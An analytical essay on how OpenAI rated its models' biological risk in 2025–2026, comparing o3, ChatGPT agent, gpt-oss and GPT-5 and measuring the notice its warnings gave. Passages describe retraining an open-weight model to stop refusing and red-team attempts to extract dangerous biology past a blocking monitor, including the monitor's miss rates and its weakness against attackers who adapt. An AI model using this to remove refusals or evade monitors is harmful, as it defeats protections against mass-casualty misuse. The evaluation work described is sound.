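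The same five steps would have supported a High rating for o3 in April. OpenAI repeated its "on the cusp" warning in o3's system card. The finished o3 was better than the early version behind deep research, and it seemed at the time to be the first OpenAI model to beat the median scientist on ProtocolQA. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence about whether o3 could help novices. SAG still found that o3 was below High.

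OpenAI has not explained the difference. It may have thought the new search abilities mattered more than anything o3 had added. The safeguards may also not have been ready in April, since OpenAI wrote in June that it had been using o3 and other models to work out problems in its monitoring and human review. If so, the date of the first High decision depended on the safeguards as well as the model.

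### August: readiness for the next update

GPT-5 is a system of several models. A router sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, which OpenAI presented as the successor to o3. The High decision was about gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI also applied it to the "pro" setting, in which the same model spends more computing power on a question by working in parallel, and ran its biology tests on that setting separately because the model was already near the threshold. The reasoning is shorter than in July:

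1. OpenAI has no definitive evidence that gpt-5-thinking meets the threshold, and the model "remains on the cusp".
2. Future updates to the model may make it more capable.
3. OpenAI wants to be ready for those updates.
4. It therefore treats the current model as High.

In July, OpenAI left open whether ChatGPT agent had already reached the High threshold. In August, it judged that GPT-5 was just short of the threshold but treated it as High, primarily to be ready in case a later version reached it.

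The argument does not require GPT-5 to be more capable than earlier models, and SecureBio found it about as capable as o3. It applies to any model that is close to the threshold and has a more capable successor on the way. That was true of o3 in April and of deep research in February, when OpenAI expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future". The one relevant difference is that OpenAI planned to update GPT-5 itself, so a more capable version might reach users without a new product launch. This is a reason to have safeguards running early, but it does not make GPT-5 more dangerous than o3 was.

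A large trial showing that novices gained almost nothing from ChatGPT agent would have undermined the July decision, but the same result for GPT-5 would not have undermined the reason for the August decision, because the next update might still have helped them.

### Why gpt-oss stayed below High

gpt-oss is an open-weight model, meaning that OpenAI published the weights. As OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges, a determined attacker could retrain such a model to stop refusing or to do harm more effectively, and OpenAI could then neither add safeguards nor take the model back. A mistaken "below High" would therefore be harder to correct for gpt-oss than for a product that runs on OpenAI's servers.

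OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. OpenAI retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible on biology tasks with a web browser. Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from the browser.

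They compared the retrained model with o3. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and did worse on the rest. On SecureBio's written tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, but SecureBio's wider assessment rated it below o3 in reliability and depth. The retrained model also scored above 20% on the long-form questions. OpenAI's system cards had used that threshold without explaining it, and Wallace and colleagues identify it as roughly a human expert's score. SAG concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High.

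The conclusion depends heavily on o3's rating. If o3 is below High and the retrained gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, then gpt-oss is below High too. But three weeks earlier OpenAI had written that its previous models were already on the cusp of High. ChatGPT agent was a little more capable than o3 and got the High safeguards, while gpt-oss was level with o3 or a little behind and did not need them. So a difference that barely showed up in OpenAI's written tests decided whether a model was safe to release openly. Wallace and colleagues mention ChatGPT agent's High treatment as a reason to test biology with special care, but they compared gpt-oss with o3, not ChatGPT agent.

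OpenAI had two better reasons for publishing gpt-oss. First, by retraining the model, OpenAI could estimate its maximum capability more closely than by testing a finished product, although Wallace and colleagues list several ways a real attacker might do better, including more training data and more elaborate tools. Second, publishing gpt-oss added little to what an attacker could already download. DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came close to the retrained gpt-oss on most biology tests, even though OpenAI had not retrained them.

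This second comparison uses a different baseline from the definition of High, which ignores what other developers have released since 2021. Wallace and colleagues warned that, judged this way, a series of open-weight releases might push the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". Their warning applies the July argument about small gains to the whole industry. OpenAI acted on that argument for ChatGPT agent, but only raised it as a caution for gpt-oss.

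OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One rejected recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the Preparedness thresholds because the test covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that removing it would leave a major gap. ProtocolQA was very important here because OpenAI cited complex protocol debugging as the skill on which gpt-oss still fell short of the thresholds for High.

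| Model | Date in 2025 | Biology compared with o3 | OpenAI's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April | | Below High | Not explained |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July | Better at finding and combining sources, otherwise similar | High safeguards, as a precaution | Small gains add up |
| gpt-oss-120b, retrained | 5 August | Similar or slightly worse | Below High | No better than o3; similar open models exist |
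| GPT-5 (gpt-5-thinking) | 7 August | Similar | High safeguards, as a precaution | Readiness for updates |

### The case for precaution

A company might have reason to add safeguards before it has definitive evidence that a model gives novices meaningful help. Let *p* be the probability that the model does, *L* the expected loss if it does and has no extra safeguards, and *c* the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards work, they are worth having whenever *pL* > *c*. Definitive evidence would put *p* close to 1, but with harm on the scale that OpenAI's framework covers, *L* could be so large that the safeguards might be worth having even if *p* were quite small.

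OpenAI did not put it this way, but its other positions are consistent with this reasoning. It regards its test results as lower bounds, so the true *p* may be higher than an estimate based on the scores. The best way to estimate *p* is a laboratory trial, and the one that ran in 2025 took its organisers more than a year.

The calculation also helps to explain why OpenAI did not treat gpt-oss as High. For a model that runs on OpenAI's servers, *c* is the cost of monitoring, plus the annoyance of biologists whose legitimate questions are refused. OpenAI had already taken on much of that burden for ChatGPT agent by the time it launched GPT-5. For an open-weight model, *c* was much larger, because a High rating would probably have meant no release at all. OpenAI could not have kept the required protections against misuse in place. The loss from a mistake might also be larger, although one more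 open model would make less difference because others were already available. OpenAI was cautious when *c* was small and relied on its test results when *c* was large. That is defensible, but it makes the rating depend on the burden of the safeguards as well as on the model's knowledge of biology.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the precaution. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its senior technical consultant Teran called the approach commendable and a model for other developers. Teran singled out the decision to classify the system as High without definitive evidence, the detailed system card and the continuous monitoring.

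Teran's reservations were about the safeguards, which included training the model to withhold dangerous detail, automated monitors, human review and the power to suspend accounts. Teran asked how well these would resist attempts to get around them, how OpenAI would vet researchers who wanted fuller access, and how quickly it would catch a malicious user. Teran did not ask whether ChatGPT agent was as capable as its High rating implied, a question that hardly mattered for judging OpenAI's caution.

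### What the label says about capability

The ratings can mislead anyone using them to follow what the models can do. o3 and GPT-5 did about equally well in SecureBio's tests, yet in August 2025 o3 was still below High while OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High. Someone who saw only the two ratings would conclude that GPT-5 was dangerous in a novice's hands and o3 was not. OpenAI's wording doesn't support that conclusion, because it described GPT-5 as on the cusp of that danger, as it had described its models in February.

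By August the rating mainly recorded which safeguards OpenAI had decided to use, but the press sometimes treated it as a measure of the model. Semafor's headline on the July decision was that OpenAI's latest model "raises bioterror risk", which reads as a finding about the model. The newsletter AI Lab Watch objected to the lower rating for o3, also on the assumption that the rating measures the model.

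A safety policy can work well with a precautionary High label. Users and governments may care more about which protections are in place than about exactly where a model stands, and OpenAI stated alongside the label that it lacked definitive evidence that the models had reached the threshold. But the label can no longer show when a model does cross the threshold, because a successor that gives novices a great deal of help will carry the same rating as one that gives them almost none.

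### Biology ratings since August 2025

OpenAI still used the precautionary wording more than a year later, when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. In the biology section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI concluded that such models should be "precautionarily treated as High", and added that laboratory studies of novices might still change this conclusion. In the card's earlier summary, it wrote more simply that Astra reaches the High level.

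By then OpenAI had set an indicative threshold for High on each of four written tests. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a correct answer, as a cautious upper limit.

| Test | Indicative threshold for High | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology (SecureBio) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
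| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four, but it passed the tacit knowledge test only if its refusals count as correct. OpenAI thought the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench might be saturated and was considering retiring both. On ProtocolQA, Astra scored slightly below the 42% that OpenAI reported for the median scientist in 2024, or about three points above it if refusals count as correct.

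These thresholds make the 2025 decisions look even more precautionary. In SecureBio's runs, o3 and GPT-5 both scored above 40% on the virology test, well over 31%. Every model in OpenAI's 2025 comparisons, including ChatGPT agent, scored below 54% on ProtocolQA and below 80% on tacit knowledge. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 had the best score on TroubleshootingBench and that every model scored below 36.4%. Two days later, it reported that GPT-5 had scored one percentage point higher than o3.

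GPT-5 therefore passed one of the four thresholds, or two if o3 was less than a point short on TroubleshootingBench. o3 passed one. OpenAI may have used other thresholds in 2025 for the tests where it published none. But if these four thresholds had applied, SAG would have had weaker grounds for a High finding than it had for Astra, and almost the same grounds for GPT-5 as for o3.

OpenAI now also tests for Critical, the level above High. For GPT-6 Astra, it used four computer-based prediction tasks, such as forecasting which mutations will appear in viruses that infect bacteria. Astra fell short of the threshold on all four, so OpenAI kept the High safeguards. OpenAI described the thresholds as preliminary. It had consulted 14 outside experts when setting them for three of the tasks.

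OpenAI launched its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both High for biological and chemical capabilities, the same as ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and Critical for cybersecurity. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biological capabilities. SecureBio delivered its final report 18 days after first getting access to the model, which is far too little time for a trial with novices.

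OpenAI has also begun to measure skills that have little to do with helping beginners. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) highlighted two exploratory tests, one of whether a model can predict which hypotheses an unpublished experiment will support and one of whether it can invent new methods in computational biology. These abilities are relevant to the Critical rating, or to the help for experts that version 2 removed from the definition of High.

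The definitions had changed little by the autumn of 2026. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI still tied High to meaningful help for novices with known threats, as in version 2 of the framework. A post OpenAI published before Astra's release repeated the April 2025 conditions for the Critical threshold in cybersecurity almost word for word. OpenAI had said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework for more capable models.

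## How much notice each step gave

OpenAI had already warned the public that the High level was near when it launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High. How much notice it gave depends on which statement you count from, and on whether you count to the date OpenAI applied the label or the date people could first use a model that deserved it.

The table counts the days from each event to the two launches.

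| Event | Date | Days to ChatGPT agent (17 July 2025) | Days to GPT-5 (7 August 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rates o1-preview Medium | 12 September 2024 | 308 | 329 |
| OpenAI calls help to experts a possible leading indicator | 5 December 2024 | 224 | 245 |
| Deep research opens to Pro subscribers | 2 February 2025 | 165 | 186 |
| First "on the cusp" warning | 25 February 2025 | 142 | 163 |
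| OpenAI repeats the warning with o3 | 16 April 2025 | 92 | 113 |
| OpenAI says upcoming models will reach High | 18 June 2025 | 29 | 50 |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | 17 July 2025 | 0 | 21 |

### From Low to Medium

The GPT-4o card of 8 August 2024 did not indicate that a Medium rating was close. Its section on biological threats covers the tests behind the Low rating and contains no forecast. OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium 35 days later. A study published in January 2024, which OpenAI had called an early warning system, found at most a mild gain from GPT-4, but that model was already on sale.

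The 35 days make the step look more sudden than it was. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May but did not publish its card until August, so about four months separated the two models. The lack of warning also mattered little, because a Medium rating added no requirements before a release.

Another 166 days passed between the Medium rating and the first "on the cusp" warning. Counting from the Medium rating gives the longest notice of High, 308 days, but this overstates the notice readers had. They could tell from the rating which level came next, but not how close it was. Until the end of January 2025, OpenAI was also saying that its models could not replace the laboratory skills novices lacked, which was a reason to think High was some way off.

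### Five months from the first warning

The longest notice period that starts from an explicit warning is 142 days, nearly five months, counted from 25 February 2025. But on that date, paying customers had already been using deep research, the product OpenAI was writing about, for 23 days.

OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the 2 February launch post, had no safety rating at first. A day later, OpenAI added a note that the early version of o3 behind the product was Medium risk. It promised to share its safety findings in a system card when it widened access to subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan. For the next 22 days, the public knew that the model was Medium but not that OpenAI's models were close to High.

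OpenAI may not have concluded by the launch that its models were on the cusp, because it kept testing afterwards. It has not said when it reached that conclusion. If it already had the evidence on 2 February, publishing it then would have given 165 days' notice.

The warning came out on the day OpenAI opened deep research to many more people. According to Engadget's *OpenAI expands Deep Research to all paying ChatGPT users*, the feature had required a $200-a-month subscription and was now also available to Plus, Team, Edu and Enterprise customers. On 24 April, 84 days before the first High label, OpenAI gave free users five queries a month, with a lighter version that ran on o4-mini once they reached the limit for the full one.

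Publishing the card with the wider release makes some sense if the risk grows with the number of users, but less if the threat could come from one determined person, for whom $200 is not much of an obstacle. Anyone preparing for such a person would have wanted the warning when the product first went on sale.

### Four weeks from the first warning about upcoming models

In February OpenAI warned about "our models" in general, without saying which one might reach High. Its launch post for deep research had said the product ran on a version of "the upcoming OpenAI o3 model", so someone who read both documents would reasonably have expected OpenAI to rate o3 High. o3 came out 50 days after the warning, and SAG found it below High. OpenAI then repeated the warning without naming another candidate.

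On 18 June, OpenAI said for the first time that upcoming models would reach High. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI placed in the same family as o3, followed 29 days later. The June statement, the last of the three, was the most useful for predicting what OpenAI would do next.

Four weeks is enough for a company to finish safeguards it has been building for months, but not for anyone else to start building their own. In the June post, OpenAI called for stronger screening of synthetic DNA orders, better early detection of new pathogens and protection of infrastructure against biological threats. These depend on governments and other companies, and would take years. OpenAI's meeting with government researchers on biological defence was due in July, the same month it launched ChatGPT agent.

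Governments had sources besides OpenAI's public statements. According to OpenAI, the US and British AI institutes had early access to o3 and o4-mini and could test their biological capabilities before the April release. The British institute also saw an early version of the safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*, reporting the June post, pointed out that the concern was not new. In May 2024, 26 nations had agreed to work together on risk thresholds for AI systems that could create biological weapons. Anthropic decided to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight weeks before OpenAI's first High label.

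GPT-5 came only 21 days after ChatGPT agent, but treating it as High was the least surprising step. OpenAI had already treated one product as High, so people could expect the same for its next leading model.

### Counting to the capability instead of the label

All these counts end when OpenAI applied the label. But the label mattered because of the help a model could give a novice, and people may have had access to that help earlier. The table shows how the notice changes depending on which model first deserved High safeguards.

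| First model that deserved High safeguards | Available from | Notice from the February warning | When the High label came |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early o3, in deep research | 2 February 2025 | −23 days | 165 days late |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 50 days | 92 days late |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 142 days | On time |
| A model later than GPT-5 | After 7 August 2025 | More than 163 days | Early |

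SecureBio found o3 and GPT-5 about equally capable in biology, so if GPT-5's High label is a finding about capability, o3 should be rated High too. In that case, the public had High capability for three months before any OpenAI product carried the label, and the label gave no notice. The February warning came 50 days before o3, the April warning came with it, and the June warning came 63 days after it.

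OpenAI said it gave GPT-5 its label to be ready for future updates, and did not present the label as a finding about capability. ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at finding and combining sources. If that was the ability that mattered, ChatGPT agent's label came on time.

The last row is also a serious possibility, and it would mean that the February warning was, if anything, too early. In the large laboratory trial of mid-2025, people who used AI models, mostly of o3's generation, did not do significantly better than people with only the internet. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, 555 days after it first said it expected its models to cross the threshold "in the near future", it still described the High treatment for biology as precautionary.

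Nobody can say which row is right without better evidence about novices. The second and third rows seem to me to fit OpenAI's account of its models best, since it described them as on the cusp in February and called ChatGPT agent a small step further.

### What commentators thought at the time

The blogger thezvi, in *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, called the April statement "a very clear warning that risk is going up" and concluded that o3 was very close to High. The blogger also credited OpenAI with admitting this openly and publishing the system card on time, when Google still had no card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

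But thezvi did not understand why results like these had not caused more concern, and noted that they still planned to read the new version of the framework. AI Lab Watch made a similar complaint in July.

thezvi also thought that OpenAI had allowed too little time for testing and had not tried hard enough to anticipate what o3 could do with better tools. The post predicted that a few more tools, especially specialised ones, might make the model much more capable. Three months later OpenAI launched a model from the same family with a visual browser and a terminal, found a small improvement in biology, and treated it as High. The April evaluations could have given more notice if OpenAI had tested o3 with the kind of tools it was about to add.

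OpenAI had replaced its framework just before releasing o3, and thezvi also worried that a company in that position could in principle move a threshold to let a model through. thezvi did not believe that OpenAI had done so, but added that "if it was yes, I wouldn't know". The warnings were also hard for outsiders to interpret, because OpenAI issued the first "on the cusp" statement under one definition of High and the second under another, without explaining whether the change had moved its models closer to the threshold.

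### What the warnings left out

None of the three statements has a date, a probability or a score that would trigger the change. "In the near future" could have meant weeks or years, so no outcome in 2025 could have proved OpenAI wrong. The sample early warning in version 1 of OpenAI's framework was more precise, with a forecast of six months.

OpenAI gave more detail about cybersecurity in the same February card. It reported that deep research had passed its indicator for Medium but fallen short of its threshold for High, even counting attempts in which the model had found hints or solutions online. It did not publish the threshold scores. For biology, it wrote only that "several" evaluations indicated its models were on the cusp of High.

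OpenAI could have given a more useful warning by forecasting, for example, a 60% chance that a model released by September would match the median scientist on open-ended ProtocolQA, and by explaining what it would do in that case. Even a rough number would have been easier to plan around than "near", and outsiders could have followed the scores from one system card to the next and checked the forecast afterwards.

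OpenAI had some excuse for not naming a score that would trigger a higher rating, since no single score decides a rating. Publishing one might have misled readers if OpenAI was going to judge the evidence as a whole.

In all three statements, OpenAI predicted that models would cross or reach the High threshold, but in July and August it applied the safeguards without definitive evidence that a model had crossed it. OpenAI had not told the public that it might adopt the label as a precaution, although it came close in June when it wrote that it wanted to be "proactive" given the stakes.

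OpenAI also kept the same wording as the event approached. It described its models as "on the cusp" in February, wrote in July that earlier models had already been there, and described GPT-5 the same way in August. Over those 163 days, a reader could not have told from the phrase whether the threshold was getting closer.

The warnings worked fairly well as a general alert, but they were a poor basis for scheduling anything. OpenAI had no obligation to publish them, and it was clear that the harm it meant was novices creating known threats. The warnings also became firmer over time, and a High label followed within five months.

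### What OpenAI did with the time

OpenAI used the months before the High label to build protections and test them on models it rated lower. The clearest example is a separate reasoning model that checks for biological and chemical risk and can block an answer before the user sees it. OpenAI added this monitor before it released o3 and o4-mini 50 days after the first warning. It also trained the models to refuse high-risk biology requests, filtered harmful material out of the training data, and was developing better classifiers to find suspicious prompts and act against accounts.

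OpenAI tested the monitor on conversations from people who had spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological material out of the models. They had flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. In a simulation, the blocking system missed four of these, a recall of 98.7%. With so few misses, the true miss rate on similar conversations could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 3%.

The simulation's larger limitation, which OpenAI acknowledged, was that it did not cover people who change their approach after the monitor blocks them, as a determined attacker would. OpenAI relied on human monitoring for those cases. In June its head of safety systems told Axios that even 99% would not be good enough, and the April result was slightly below that. The monitor was a real protection that the framework did not yet require, but it was unfinished by the June standard.

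OpenAI then improved the system on live traffic, and by July it had considerably more safeguards. OpenAI reported that a fast classifier picked out conversations about biology across all of ChatGPT agent's traffic, and a slower reasoning monitor judged them. OpenAI also had a detailed threat model reviewed by outside experts, a procedure for fixing newly found weaknesses, and a public programme that rewarded people for reporting them.

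In OpenAI's July figures, ChatGPT agent's own training produced a safe answer to 87.9% of hard prompts from testers with relevant doctorates, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini. On another challenging set, the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI had deliberately included attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, along with borderline cases. Recall depends heavily on who chose the examples, so the drop from April's 98.7% doesn't show that the monitor got worse.

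To make these preparations, OpenAI had to believe that High was near, but it did not have to say so publicly. The public warnings could only help people outside the company, and it is much harder to find anything those people did differently because of them.

### Notice compared with the framework's own aim

In version 1 of its framework, OpenAI aimed to give itself, rather than the public, lead time. Its rules on security and release for High models also applied when it only forecast that a model would reach High, so that the protections would be ready by the time the model did.

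The February warning was such a forecast, and those rules applied to it for 49 days, until OpenAI replaced them. In the introduction to version 2, OpenAI wrote that the limits of its models had so far been a reason for confidence, but that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. It published this the day before it released o3, which it rated below High.

OpenAI did well on lead time. In the ChatGPT agent card, it wrote that its biological and chemical safeguards built on "more than a year of efforts", so the work had begun by July 2024, before OpenAI had rated any model Medium for biology. SAG judged the finished safeguards sufficient before the launch. OpenAI published less about its security against theft, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether that was ready too.

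While OpenAI was preparing, it gave the public at most 142 days' notice through a general warning and 29 days' notice through a warning about upcoming models. Neither version of the framework required more notice.

If o3 already warranted High safeguards, OpenAI did less well even by its own aim. OpenAI had a monitor running on the day it released o3, but because it rated the model below High, it did not have to produce the Safeguards Report that would have shown whether the protections were sufficient. It produced that report 92 days later, for a different product.

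Warnings of this kind matter less now that OpenAI treats its leading models as High from the start, but outsiders still need to know what each new version can do. In April 2025 thezvi argued that o3-pro, a version of o3 expected within weeks, needed its own system card because o3 was so close to the thresholds. OpenAI later tested GPT-5's "pro" setting separately for biology. But a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *the current sota model was released without safety evals*, points out that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a system card only for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and argues that the same had happened with GPT-5.2 Pro. When a version is released this way, the public gets no warning beforehand and no test results for it on release day.
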